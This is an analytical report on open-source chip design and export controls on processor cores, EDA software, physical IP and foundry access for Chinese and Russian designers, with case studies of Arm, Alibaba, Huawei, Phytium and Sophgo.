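Hsu's *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* shows how little labour a small core now requires. Working alone on one computer, Hsu had an AI agent write, test and lay out a basic 32-bit RISC-V processor with free tools. The five-stage version met a 100 MHz target on SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. The same RTL reached a calculated 1.55 GHz on ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process whose layouts no foundry can manufacture.

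Hobbyists can also get Linux-capable chips made. *Taping Out KianV* (Ansell, 2026) describes a 32-bit design being prepared for tape-out in GlobalFoundries' 180-nanometre process, through a crowdfunded service that makes 1,000 chips of a customer's design.

| Design | Process | Clock speed | Area | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basilisk | IHP, 130 nm | 62 MHz; 102 MHz at higher voltage | 34 mm² | Manufactured and measured |
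| MLEM | IHP, 130 nm | 80 MHz | 5 mm² | Manufactured and measured |
| iEDA, five-stage core | 110 nm | Not given | Not given | Manufactured and started |
| iEDA, 11-stage cores | 110 nm and 28 nm | Not given | Not given | Taped out |
| Slice-1 | Nangate library, 45 nm | 500 MHz expected | Not given | Synthesised only |
| Hsu's five-stage core | ASAP7, 7 nm model | 1.55 GHz calculated | Not given | Laid out only |

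### Why these results say little about 7 nanometres

In Hsu's two results, the same RTL ran 15 times as fast on the 7-nanometre model as on the 130-nanometre process, so a clock speed can be a better measure of the process than of the design software. To judge the software, one would need to compare each result with the speed of a layout of the same core made with commercial tools.

The software's weaknesses also matter more on finer processes. At 130 nanometres, most of the delay on a path comes from the gates. At 7 nanometres, the wires are much thinner and more resistive, so the delay depends heavily on where the gates are. Yosys chooses the gates before they are placed. In 2024, OpenROAD could enlarge gates and strengthen weak signals after placement, but it could not rearrange the logic. A commercial tool can choose different gates at that stage.

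A 7-nanometre foundry's rules are also far more complicated. Where the factory uses multipatterning, the layout software has to assign neighbouring wires to different masks. Supposedly identical transistors also differ more from one another, so designers must check the timing under many more combinations of voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation. ASAP7 models only some of these complications.

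Basilisk is also far smaller than a large server processor. It has roughly 11 million transistors, counting four for each gate, compared with tens of billions. Placement and routing took Sauter and colleagues about 21 hours per million gates on an old Intel server. At that rate, 100 million gates would take almost three months on one machine. Designers would divide the chip into blocks and place and route them in parallel on faster computers, but they would then have to make the blocks work together.

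Mistakes are also more expensive. Reinsch and Junusova (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS study, projected that designing a 2-nanometre chip would cost $725 million. A company spending even a tenth of that has little reason to save on software licences by using tools unproven on its process. It would use them only if it could not buy the commercial ones.

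Designers who support open tools make much the same choice. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025), which describes work linked to the Basilisk group, acknowledges that its designers used commercial tools for their larger chips and that these tools "clearly outperform" the free ones. The designers were then using free tools to lay out a processor cluster at 22 nanometres. Measurements from a finished chip would be much better evidence than Basilisk. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes student chips that a Danish university designed with free tools at 130 nanometres, and others that the KTH institute in Stockholm designed with commercial tools at 22. *Reproducibility in open-source RISC-V HW flows* (2026) lists the lack of advanced EDA tools and the long time needed to optimise, debug and check a layout among the main bottlenecks for RISC-V designers.

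Losing access to commercial design software would therefore modestly harm a company making simple controllers at 110 or 130 nanometres. Its chips might be slower and larger, and it would need to find someone to run the final checks. The company could probably still produce a chip at 28 nanometres, though no published figures show how good it would be. None of these trials has produced a working chip at 7 nanometres.

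### Physical IP

Even with better layout software, a designer would still depend on physical IP. Vendors license some circuit blocks as RTL, which the customer can lay out on any process, and others as finished layouts for one process. A memory interface usually needs both. The controller, which schedules reads and writes, is ordinary digital logic. The PHY, which drives the wires to the memory chips, contains analogue circuits that engineers have to design and measure for each process.

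Basilisk avoided the problem by using slow, fully digital interfaces. Its memory connection carries at most 124 MB per second. SpacemiT's V100 server chip has eight channels of DDR5-4800 memory, and each can carry 38.4 GB per second, about 310 times as much. Basilisk's link to other chips carries 62 million bits per second, while a single PCIe 5.0 lane carries 32 billion.

At those speeds each bit lasts a fraction of a nanosecond. The PHY has to correct for distortion in the circuit board and for changes in temperature, and simulation alone can't show that it works. Buyers therefore prefer a block that its vendor has already manufactured and tested on the same process. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* identifies the difficulty of designing open PHYs and the lack of open kits for advanced processes as the main remaining obstacles to open chips.

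| Block | Main Western suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| DDR memory interfaces | Synopsys, Cadence | Innosilicon, UniVista |
| PCIe and other high-speed links | Synopsys, Cadence, Alphawave | Innosilicon, UniVista, VeriSilicon |
| Standard cells and on-chip memory | Synopsys, Arm, and the foundries themselves | Chinese foundries, VeriSilicon |

American and British companies held over 90 percent of the market for licensed circuit designs in 2019, according to Reinsch and Junusova. In 2020 Arm had 40 percent, Synopsys 20 percent and Cadence 6 percent. These figures include processor cores, which account for most of Arm's share, so they understate how much Synopsys dominates interface designs. China's largest supplier, VeriSilicon, had 3 percent in 2022, with $133.6 million in revenue from licensed designs. There is little public evidence on how Chinese interface blocks compare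 with Western ones in speed or reliability.

The choice of foundry matters more for these blocks than for any other design input. A Chinese company that manufactures at TSMC can choose among Western blocks that others have already used there. SMIC, China's largest foundry, is on the Entity List, so American vendors cannot freely exchange the process data needed to adapt a PHY to its factories. For SMIC's most advanced processes, designers mostly have to rely on Chinese suppliers or develop the blocks themselves. Standard cells are easier to obtain because a foundry can supply its own.

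SpacemiT has at least shown that a Chinese company can put DDR5 and PCIe 5.0 on a 12-nanometre chip, though it is unclear who designed the PHYs.

### China's EDA market and its domestic tools

China's EDA market was worth $1.69 billion in 2023, about a tenth of the world total. Reinsch and Junusova put the combined share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens at nearly 70 percent, down from around 90 percent some six years earlier, but elsewhere in the same study they put it at over 80 percent. They also cite an estimate by ICwise, a Shanghai consultancy, that the share fell from 90 percent in 2021 to about 80 percent in 2023. The estimates probably differ because they use different dates and definitions of the market. Both comparisons over time show the share falling, and all the estimates are above two-thirds.

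Reinsch and Junusova disclose that the study's sponsors included the equipment maker Applied Materials and SEMI's alliance of design-software companies. These businesses lose sales to export controls and would benefit if policymakers believed that the controls strengthen Chinese competitors.

Chinese companies had 12.5 percent of China's market for chip design software in 2022, the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reported. The largest, Empyrean, had about 6 percent. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market researcher, put Cadence's Chinese revenue at $550 million in fiscal 2024. That figure includes circuit blocks and emulators as well as software, but it is still several times what Empyrean's share of the market would bring in.

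The number of Chinese design-software suppliers is a less useful guide, because a design passes through more than 40 steps and having a tool in each category doesn't guarantee that one program's output will work well in the next. TechNode (2025) counted at least 60 suppliers during that year's suspension of American sales, more than in the rest of the world combined, and found that they covered nearly all categories of tool. 鉅亨網 put the coverage at about 70 percent of categories and added that the tools did not yet form a complete design flow.

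| Step | Leading Western suppliers | Chinese tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Synopsys, Cadence | Giga Design Automation |
| Placement, clock tree and routing | Synopsys, Cadence | Giga Design Automation; iEDA, used at 110 and 28 nm |
| Timing analysis | Synopsys, Cadence | Giga Design Automation, Empyrean, iEDA |
| Rule checks | Siemens | Empyrean |
| Analogue circuit design | Cadence, Synopsys | Empyrean, Primarius |

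Empyrean is strongest in analogue design, where it sells tools for every step. For digital chips such as processors, Chinese companies have mostly sold tools for single steps. Huawei announced in 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed EDA tools for processes of 14 nanometres and above, but outsiders have not been able to test them. Support for one process generation doesn't automatically carry over to the next, because toolmakers develop each version together with a foundry. Western companies do this with TSMC and Samsung years before a process enters production. Chinese toolmakers can work most closely with SMIC, whose processes are older than those of TSMC and Samsung.

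Reinsch and Junusova expected China to replace individual steps over the next few years, but not the whole flow or the tools for the newest processes. They cited experts who thought leading Chinese tools were at least a decade away. It may take less time if AI agents speed up the writing of design software as they have other programming. The gap already matters for the newest transistors, known as gate-all-around, because Western vendors have removed support for them from some products to comply with the 3D006 control, so Chinese customers can keep buying the rest.

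The most concentrated dependency is on Siemens' rule checker, Calibre. More than 90 percent of chip designers use it, and it holds over 70 percent of the Chinese market for such tools, according to figures from the Chinese business site 36Kr that TrendForce repeated. Empyrean sells a rival, but a foundry has to write and test a separate set of rule files for it. SMIC has a strong incentive to do this for its Chinese customers. TSMC has much less incentive, so a Chinese designer who manufactures in Taiwan would find Calibre harder to replace than one who manufactures in China.

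## Case reports: core licences and design software withheld

Suppliers have already withheld processor cores and design software from Chinese and Russian companies. These cases show only roughly how much a refusal harms a chip designer, because other restrictions took effect at about the same time in each case.

| Case | Layer | Legal instrument | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and Huawei, 2019 | Proprietary cores and support | US Entity List | About five months |
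| Arm and Alibaba, 2022 | Fast proprietary cores | US and British control lists | Continuing |
| US design software for China, 2025 | EDA software and physical IP | US letters to suppliers | About six weeks |
| Russia since 2022 | Cores, EDA software and manufacturing | Export controls on the whole country, and sanctions | Continuing |

### Arm and Alibaba

In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba could not license Arm's Neoverse V1 and V2 server cores. Arm had concluded that the United States and Britain would not approve the export because the cores were too fast, according to Reuters' *U.S., UK export controls hit China's access to Arm's chip designs* (2022). Arm apparently never applied for a licence. According to Silicon UK's *ARM Refuses To Sell Advanced Chip Designs To Alibaba*, the Financial Times put the odds of getting one very low.

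The Financial Times' sources traced the problem to the Wassenaar list, where entry 3E002 originated. That entry is much older than the US chip rules of October 2022, so the licence requirement was probably not new, though the chances of getting a licence had changed.

Arm's published specifications suggest which Neoverse cores needed an export licence. The N2 has two 128-bit vector pipes, the V1 has two 256-bit pipes, and the V2 has four 128-bit pipes. If each fused multiply-add counts as one result, the N2 produces four 64-bit results per cycle, the most that 3E002.b allows without a licence, while the V1 and V2 each produce eight. Alibaba's Yitian 710 server chip, from 2021, reportedly uses the N2. Arm doesn't publish its classifications, but this pattern is consistent with counting a fused multiply-add as one result.

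3E002 does not depend on the instruction set, so an American or British vendor of a RISC-V core with the V2's vector units would need the same licences and would have the same reason to expect a refusal.

Alibaba lost less than the engineers' reaction implied. One engineer at its chip unit, T-Head, complained to the Financial Times that Western companies would not sell it good products at any price, and noted that Amazon was already using the V series. But Arm told Reuters that it had a process for offering Chinese customers designs that met their needs within the rules. In the jia.je tests, the Neoverse N3, the N2's successor, came within 3 percent of the V2 on general software. If Arm treats the N3 like the N2, a Chinese designer can still license a core that almost matches the V2 on such software. The loss is greater in scientific computing, which uses the wide vector units, and when the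 N3 is compared with the newer V3.

### Arm's filings since 2022

Arm described the effects of export controls to investors before its 2023 share sale. According to Export Compliance Daily (2023), Arm thought it was unlikely to get a US or British export licence for its fastest Neoverse processor. It had also released a modified version of its interconnect, the on-chip network that links cores, to stay below US performance thresholds for China, and had begun requiring licensees to disclose which factories would make their chips.

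Arm's *Form 20-F* (2025) repeated the warning about Neoverse licences and added that Britain had brought its advanced-computing controls closer to the American ones that May. In its accounts for the same year, Arm (2025) described the effect of US restrictions on its licensing as isolated. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) reported no material impact from its inability to sell such processors into China. Arm had met demand with cores below the thresholds, and its total revenue had grown 23 percent to $4.92 billion.

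These figures measure the harm to Arm, not how many Chinese server projects were scaled back or stopped. Arm still earns fees and royalties when a customer settles for a slower core.

Chinese companies can also buy the withheld cores inside a finished chip. In March 2026 Arm introduced its first in-house processor, the AGI CPU, which uses Neoverse V3 cores. Tom's Hardware's *Arm to sell its new AGI CPU in China* explained that Arm can sell it there because the buyer receives a product, not the design. Lenovo and ByteDance's cloud unit became the first Chinese customers, according to Caixin's *Arm Lands Lenovo, ByteDance Unit as First China Customers for AGI Chip* (2026). The controls therefore hold back Chinese companies that design server processors much more than those that only use them.

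The US government could try to close this route. Rene Haas, Arm's chief executive, considers a ban on AI processors of this type nearly impossible, because officials would struggle to set the kind of performance and memory limits they set for graphics chips (The Standard's *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*). But Haas was defending a new product, and the Wassenaar governments have already written numerical limits for core designs. They could try the same for finished processors, though a low limit would also cover many ordinary servers.

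### What Alibaba did next

Alibaba's research arm unveiled the XuanTie C950, a RISC-V server processor, in March 2026, 39 months after the Arm refusal became public. CnTechPost's *Alibaba unveils flagship RISC-V chip XuanTie C950 to meet surging AI demand* (2026) reported a 5-nanometre process, clock speeds up to 3.2 GHz and a single-core score above 70. The score is for the integer half of SPEC CPU2006 and equals about 22 points per GHz, compared with the 14.7 to 16.7 that XiangShan's engineers calculated for Kunminghu.

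The newer 2017 suite allows a rough comparison with Arm. *Alibaba delivers RISC-V server chip optimized to run China’s top AI models* (Sharwood, 2026) gives a result of "2.6GHz" from photographs of the launch, which almost certainly means 2.6 points per GHz. At 3.2 GHz, the C950 would score 8.3, about the same as the V2's 8.23 in the jia.je tests. The compiler settings probably differed, and they can change such scores by 14 percent. Sharwood was less impressed and cited an analysis that put the C950 nearly level with Apple's M1 from 2020.

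If Alibaba's figures hold, it matched the V2 about three and a half years after Arm announced that core. The C950 has also run outside simulation. In August 2026 a 64-core version ran a language model with 27 billion parameters at 30 tokens per second without a graphics processor, according to 钟 (2026), in *阿里玄铁C950成全球首款原生运行27B大模型的RISC-V服务器CPU*. Generating each token normally means reading every parameter from memory. Even at half a byte per parameter, that takes 405 GB per second (13.5 GB × 30), a third more than the eight memory channels of SpacemiT's V100 can carry. Unless Alibaba used a shortcut such as predicting several tokens at once, it must also have obtained a very fast memory interface.

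The same article names TSMC as the manufacturer. Alibaba did not disclose the manufacturer at the launch, but TrendForce repeated a Nikkei report that it might be TSMC. Alibaba may therefore have replaced a British core with its own but still depend on a Taiwanese factory.

Alibaba had designed the C910 by about 2019, so the refusal did not start this work. It probably made the work more urgent, as did the demand for AI computing. Even without the refusal, the work would have saved Alibaba from paying royalties to Arm.

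### Arm and Huawei

The earlier Huawei case depended on where Arm's engineers did their work. The US government put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Within days, Arm told its staff to halt all active contracts, support and pending business with Huawei, according to an internal memo obtained by the BBC. Arm is a British company, but it designs some of its cores in Texas and California, and it explained in the memo that its products contained US-origin technology.

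The Entity List covers only items subject to the EAR, so Arm's lawyers had to examine the designs one at a time. A core written in Texas was clearly covered, but one written in Cambridge was covered only if controlled American content made up more than 25 percent of its value. Content counts as controlled only if it would need a licence for China on its own. For example, Arm could deliver a $10 million Cambridge core with $2 million of controlled American content to Huawei without a US licence, but would need one if that content were worth $3 million.

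In October 2019 Arm announced that its v8 architecture and the next one were of UK origin and that it could continue to supply Huawei. Arm had suspended supply for about five months.

Huawei could keep designing chips throughout because it already had a long-term licence for the v8 instruction set, the RTL of several Arm cores, and engineers who designed their own cores. Its Kirin 990 phone chip appeared on schedule in September 2019 with the Cortex-A76, a core from the previous year. The next chip, the Kirin 9000, used the newer Cortex-A77, but this is poor evidence that Arm resumed deliveries. Arm announced the A77 less than two weeks after the Entity Listing, and leading customers usually receive a design before its announcement, so Huawei may already have had it.

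In 2020 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule and cut Huawei off from TSMC, so nobody can tell how long Huawei could have competed without new Arm cores.

Arm's lawyers reached a favourable conclusion under the 2019 rules, but BIS can change those rules. Arm warned investors in 2025 that a lower threshold for American content, or a broader direct product rule, would put more of its designs under US control. A RISC-V vendor with teams in several countries, such as Andes, faces the same risk.

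### The 2025 suspension of EDA sales

On 23 May 2025 BIS began sending letters to the main suppliers of design software. Such a letter can require the recipient to obtain a licence without any change to the published regulations. Cadence disclosed that it now needed a licence to supply items under 3D991 and 3E991, the entries for ordinary design software and technology, to anyone in China or to Chinese military users anywhere. Most Chinese customers could previously buy these items without a licence.

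Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and withdrew the financial forecast it had issued eight days earlier. It told its staff in China to stop sales and services and accept no new orders, and it closed its support website to customers there. Siemens also restricted access. It is a German company, but its EDA business is based in Oregon.

Chinese engineers could keep using installed programs as long as their licence keys were valid. Vendors usually sell this software for a fixed term, often about three years. If three-year terms end on evenly spread dates, only about 4 percent of customers would come up for renewal during a 40-day suspension (40 ÷ 1,095), compared with 11 percent for one-year terms. Everyone else still lost updates, bug fixes and help from the vendor's engineers, which matter most to a team about to tape out.

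BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July. Synopsys expected to restore access within three business days, and Siemens announced that it had resumed sales and support.

Cadence raised its full-year forecast at the end of July, but Synopsys reported in September that its revenue from circuit blocks had fallen by about 8 percent from a year earlier. Synopsys attributed the fall to disruption to new chip projects in China, its own product decisions and problems at a large foundry customer. Its shares lost more than a third of their value in a day. A short refusal probably affects physical IP more than software because customers buy blocks when they start a chip, while their software licences continue across projects.

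Chinese suppliers treated the suspension as a sales opportunity, and UniVista offered free trials of its main products. Shares in Empyrean and Primarius jumped. But six weeks is much too short for a large company to change its whole design flow, and no major Chinese designer announced that it had done so.

The letters were also part of a wider trade dispute. In April, China had begun requiring licences to export several rare earths and magnets, and the United States had restricted sales of jet-engine parts and ethane as well as design software. Washington withdrew its restrictions after the two governments agreed on rare-earth supplies. Because China regained access to the software by withholding rare earths, the episode provides little evidence of how well its designers could have managed without American tools for a year or two.

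An enforcement case from the same month shows how a customer can evade even a permanent refusal. Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for supplying design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. The university had bought the tools under another name, and employees at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew this.

### The rules for EDA sales now

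The withdrawal restored the rules in the control list, so an unlisted Chinese company can again buy most design software without a licence. Some tools for the most advanced chips still require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), did not change the list's entries for design software.

Chinese buyers have reason to doubt that this will last. In October 2025 President Trump threatened to restrict exports of "any and all critical software" to China, then dropped the threat after meeting President Xi at the end of the month. BIS could also send the suppliers new letters at any time. A Chinese company choosing software for a three-year project has to consider the risk of new restrictions as well as the quality of the tools.

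### Russia since 2022

Russia has faced the most complete refusal of core licences and design software. The United States imposed export controls on the whole country when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Taiwan, Britain and the European Union introduced their own. In May 2022 Britain froze the assets of Russia's two best-known processor designers, Baikal Electronics and MCST, and barred British companies from dealing with them. Arm could therefore no longer license new cores to Baikal, whose main products used Arm cores. The large EDA suppliers also stopped doing business in Russia.

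Russian companies had designed server chips before the invasion, but they relied on TSMC to make them.

| Chip | Cores | Process | Clock speed | Can a Russian factory make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baikal-S | 48 Arm Cortex-A75 | TSMC, 16 nm | 2 GHz | No |
| Elbrus-16C | 16 of MCST's own | TSMC, 16 nm | 2 GHz | No |
| MIK32 | One open RISC-V core | Mikron, 180 nm | 32 MHz | Yes |

The Elbrus is the most informative of the three. MCST owns its instruction set, core and compiler, so no foreign licensor could withdraw them, but MCST still lost its server chip when TSMC stopped supplying Russia. MCST considered moving production to Mikron, near Moscow, whose finest process was 90 nanometres. An earlier Elbrus made there ran at 300 MHz.

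Mikron's MIK32 is a microcontroller for meters, sensors and simple industrial equipment. Its core is the SCR1, which the St Petersburg company Syntacore wrote and published in 2017. The chip has 16 KB of RAM, far too little for Linux. Mikron began the project before the invasion and continued it after the US Treasury sanctioned the company in March 2022. Withholding cores or compilers could hardly have stopped the project, since both were public, and free layout software can handle a chip of this size.

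Russia could probably make a better chip than the MIK32 at home. ETH Zurich's Basilisk runs Linux at 62 MHz on a 130-nanometre process, so a 90-nanometre factory should be able to make a modest Linux processor from an open core. Such a processor would be useful in a router or an industrial controller but could not replace the Baikal-S.

Russian companies' interest in RISC-V also predates the sanctions. In 2021 the server maker Yadro, which owned Syntacore, and the state company Rostec planned an eight-core RISC-V laptop chip for 2025, with a 2 GHz clock and a 12-nanometre process. No Russian factory could make the chip. Baikal has invested in CloudBEAR, another Russian core designer, and announced its own RISC-V microcontroller. For servers, the Russian company Tramplin has announced processors based on designs from the Chinese company Loongson.

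More than four years after the invasion of Ukraine, Russian engineers can still write cores, adapt open ones and lay out simple chips, but no Russian factory can make the server chips they designed in 2021. Russian users can still buy foreign processors imported through other countries, at higher prices.

### Whether refusals speed up substitution

Many critics of export controls argue that a customer who is refused will start paying domestic suppliers, which use the money and feedback to improve, while the foreign vendor loses revenue and future influence. Supporters answer that a delay is worth having, particularly when a technology is advancing quickly. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, so Washington should combine targeted restrictions with investment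 at home.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, addresses a related dispute about AI computing power. It estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030 under a policy of selling China access to American computing and under one of strict enforcement.

| US policy | China expands chip production slowly | China expands it quickly |
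|---|---|---|
| Continued sales | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in both columns. But if strict enforcement causes China to expand production quickly, the choice is between strict enforcement with fast expansion and weaker enforcement with slower expansion (the top left and bottom right cells), and the lead is fivefold in both. Washington would then have gained only a larger lead in the meantime, 12 times instead of 7 in 2027. Rhodium's estimates cover the supply of AI chips, but the same reasoning applies to cores and design software. The case for withholding them depends on how much of the substitute would have appeared anyway.

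Alibaba was designing RISC-V cores three years before Arm turned it away, which suggests that much of the move to substitutes would have happened without the restrictions. In design software, foreign suppliers were losing share of the Chinese market before the 2025 letters, although earlier American restrictions may have contributed to that. Russia's experience shows that need doesn't always produce a substitute. Its designers needed a modern chip factory more urgently than any Chinese company needed a Neoverse core, and four years later they still had none.

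Short refusals have the worst balance of benefits and drawbacks. The suspensions of 2019 and 2025 delayed few chips, but they showed every Chinese customer that it could suddenly lose its supplier. A lasting refusal imposes a lasting delay, but has less effect as the substitute improves. Alibaba advertises the C950 as more than three times as fast as its predecessor, the C920. The V2 core that Arm withheld in 2022 was therefore roughly three times as fast as Alibaba's own RISC-V designs. If Alibaba's scores are right, the Neoverse V3 that Arm withholds today is only about a fifth faster than the C950.

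## Case reports: design services and contract manufacturing withheld

Alibaba replaced the cores that Arm withheld, but it still needs a foundry to make its chips, probably TSMC. Smaller designers often also depend on a design-service firm, which prepares the layout and places the order with the foundry. Phytium lost its design-service firm after the United States put Phytium on the Entity List in 2021, and Sophgo lost access to TSMC in 2024. After the Sophgo case, BIS wrote a general rule for advanced foundries, which it tightened on 19 November 2026.

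### What design-service firms do

Alchip and Global Unichip (GUC) in Taiwan and VeriSilicon in Shanghai turn other companies' designs into chips. A client may bring finished RTL or only a specification. The firm does the physical design and, under a "turnkey" contract, also buys the wafers, arranges packaging and testing, and sells the client finished chips. The client pays an engineering fee first and then a price per chip that includes the firm's margin.

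A design-service firm can keep a large layout team busy by moving engineers between clients, which a company that designs one chip every three years can't do. The firm already has the EDA licences and the foundry's process design kit, and it knows which circuit blocks worked in its earlier chips. It also has more influence with the foundry. TSMC works directly with its largest customers and leaves many smaller ones to partners such as GUC, in which it is the largest shareholder. A firm that combines the orders of twenty clients can book capacity that none of them could get alone.

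The client may never hold the full layout or the process design kit. If the design services firm stops work, the client still has its RTL but must hire another firm and repeat much of the physical design. A Chinese client could go to VeriSilicon or to Brite Semiconductor, in which SMIC holds a stake. Either could take over Alchip's design work, but not TSMC's manufacturing.

### Phytium and Alchip

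Phytium, based in Tianjin, designs processors that use Arm's instruction set. They run in Chinese government computers and in supercomputers. Alchip handled the physical design and production of Phytium's advanced chips, and TSMC made them.

BIS put Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List on 8 April 2021, citing supercomputers used by the Chinese military. The Washington Post had reported the day before that a military research centre used a machine with Phytium chips to simulate hypersonic flight. Within about a week Alchip halted production for Phytium, and TSMC reportedly stopped taking new orders from the company. Phytium had provided nearly two-fifths of Alchip's revenue in 2020, and Alchip's shares fell sharply.

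Alchip and TSMC probably did more than US law required. Unless Phytium's chips had enough controlled American content, the companies needed a US licence only if a direct product rule applied, and in April 2021 the Entity List version of that rule applied only to Huawei and its affiliates. But both companies depended on American technology and customers, so a dispute with Washington could have cost them far more than losing Phytium's orders. BIS extended the rule to Phytium in October 2022, when it created footnote 4 and applied it to the company.

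Phytium kept its RTL, its Arm licence and its engineers. It has since released new server processors without naming the factory that makes them, so outsiders can't tell how much time it lost. Alchip recovered completely by winning orders for AI chips from North American customers, and is now several times larger than it was in 2021.

### Sophgo and TSMC

Sophgo is a Chinese designer of AI and RISC-V chips with ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The die matched one that Sophgo had ordered, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

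American politicians don't believe that denial. In an August 2026 letter to BIS, the House Select Committee on China (2026) called Sophgo a front company for Huawei. According to the letter, Sophgo ordered about $500 million of wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee put the number of chips at "potentially millions". TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty and has dropped other customers over similar suspicions.

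A foundry can easily miss such a scheme because it receives a layout, which describes shapes on silicon, and learns what the chip is for from the customer. BIS (2025) acknowledged that a chip's performance is hard to judge from its design file and that contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the file. Customers can also have another company package the die with memory and other dies, so a die that looks modest alone may become part of a restricted AI processor.

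In January 2025, BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 16 organisations, 14 in China and two in Singapore. The agency's press release named Sophgo among them. The law firm Thompson Hine summarised the reasons as work on advanced chips for weapons and surveillance, supplies to Chinese police, and a risk of diversion to Huawei. All 16 entries carry footnote 4, and BIS reviews licence applications under a presumption of denial. The listing turned TSMC's decision to stop supplying Sophgo into a legal restriction that also covers other foundries using American equipment.

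### What became of the SG2380

Sophgo's SG2380, a chip with SiFive cores meant mainly for small desktop computers, was due in 2024. It was already late when TSMC cut Sophgo off, and it appears never to have reached customers. Sophgo's older server chip, the SG2044, was further along. TSMC evidently made at least some of the wafers for it, since researchers in Jülich and Bologna have tested the chip.

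The SG2380 probably did not fail for lack of access to the cores. Sophgo had announced its use of them in 2023, before either refusal, and could have kept any RTL that SiFive had already delivered. But after the listing, SiFive needed a licence to send corrections or answer technical questions. A Chinese foundry might have made the chip, but Sophgo would have needed a new layout and new physical IP for that foundry's process. The project was late anyway, so the refusals may not be the only reason it failed.

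### The January 2025 foundry rule

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and foundries had two more weeks to comply. BIS had told foundries to treat a chip as suspicious if its package contained more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used in most large AI processors. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits for AI chips.

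A foundry now goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether the chip is an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit". This means a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer, or one with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. A 12-nanometre chip qualifies, but an ordinary 28-nanometre chip does not.
2. If the chip qualifies, the foundry must presume that it falls under 3A090.a, the part of the AI-chip entry for the most powerful chips, and that it is meant for data centres. The customer's own description is not enough to overcome this.
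3. The foundry checks the designer. The presumption ends if BIS has approved the designer, or if the designer meets the conditions to be "authorized".
4. Otherwise, the foundry can package the chip itself outside China and other arms-embargoed destinations, and attest that the finished package has few enough transistors. An approved packaging company can give the same attestation.

The original list of approved designers has 33 names, including Nvidia, Qualcomm, Apple and MediaTek but no specialist RISC-V company. To join the list, a designer has to give BIS information about its ownership and record-keeping, and several US agencies review the application. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can't be approved.

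Authorized designers don't need this review at first. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of two groups of mostly allied countries, and may not be in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent. The designer gives the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry also completes a questionnaire on warning signs, such as a customer that seems to be overpaying or a freight company listed as the final destination.

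BIS meant authorized IC designer status to be temporary and planned to limit it from 13 April 2026, but its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer that has applied for approval can remain authorized for only 180 days. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at BIS, told S&P Global that the extension lets designers from allied countries carry on as before.

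The transistor limit is 30 billion for the whole package. For packages without HBM it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Nobody has to count the transistors in the design. The foundry multiplies the density its process can achieve by the area of each die, then adds up the dies:

estimated transistors = density per mm² × die area in mm²

This method counts empty or sparsely filled areas as if they were full. But the foundry can measure the area and knows the density of its own process, so the customer can't easily misstate the result.

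### Doubt about enforcement

The presumption only matters if a chip under 3A090.a needs a licence. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule required one for such chips worldwide, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. A foundry could therefore argue that its own duties had lapsed. The House Select Committee on China raised this problem in its August 2026 letter, and added that, to its knowledge, foundries including TSMC had continued to follow the rule.

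Two senators, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Andy Kim, had written to BIS in June about another gap. The Star's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (2026) reported their concern that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could order custom chips. They warned that the gap would undermine every other American restriction on China's access to computing power.

### The November 2026 amendment

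The 19 November rule removed the worldwide requirement but kept the presumption for foundries. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it was reducing the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in destinations where AI chips need a licence. Morrison Foerster said the change also depends on where a designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

The Korean newspaper ETNews described the change in detail. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, neither version of the transistor count is now available if the designer or its ultimate parent is in any of these places:

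- Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which BIS uses for destinations of concern, including China and Russia;
- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a high risk of diversion.

These designers can overcome the presumption only through approved or authorized status. A genuine start-up in Singapore can apply for approval, but a Chinese company cannot. The Chinese company therefore has no way to show a foundry that its advanced chip is not an AI chip, so either it or the foundry would have to apply for a licence.

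이 said the aim was to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in Southeast Asia, designing an AI chip with fewer transistors than the limit, and having it made in South Korea or Taiwan. Korean companies may lose business as a result. Small designers had been the main users of the transistor count. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean.

### One server processor and two designers

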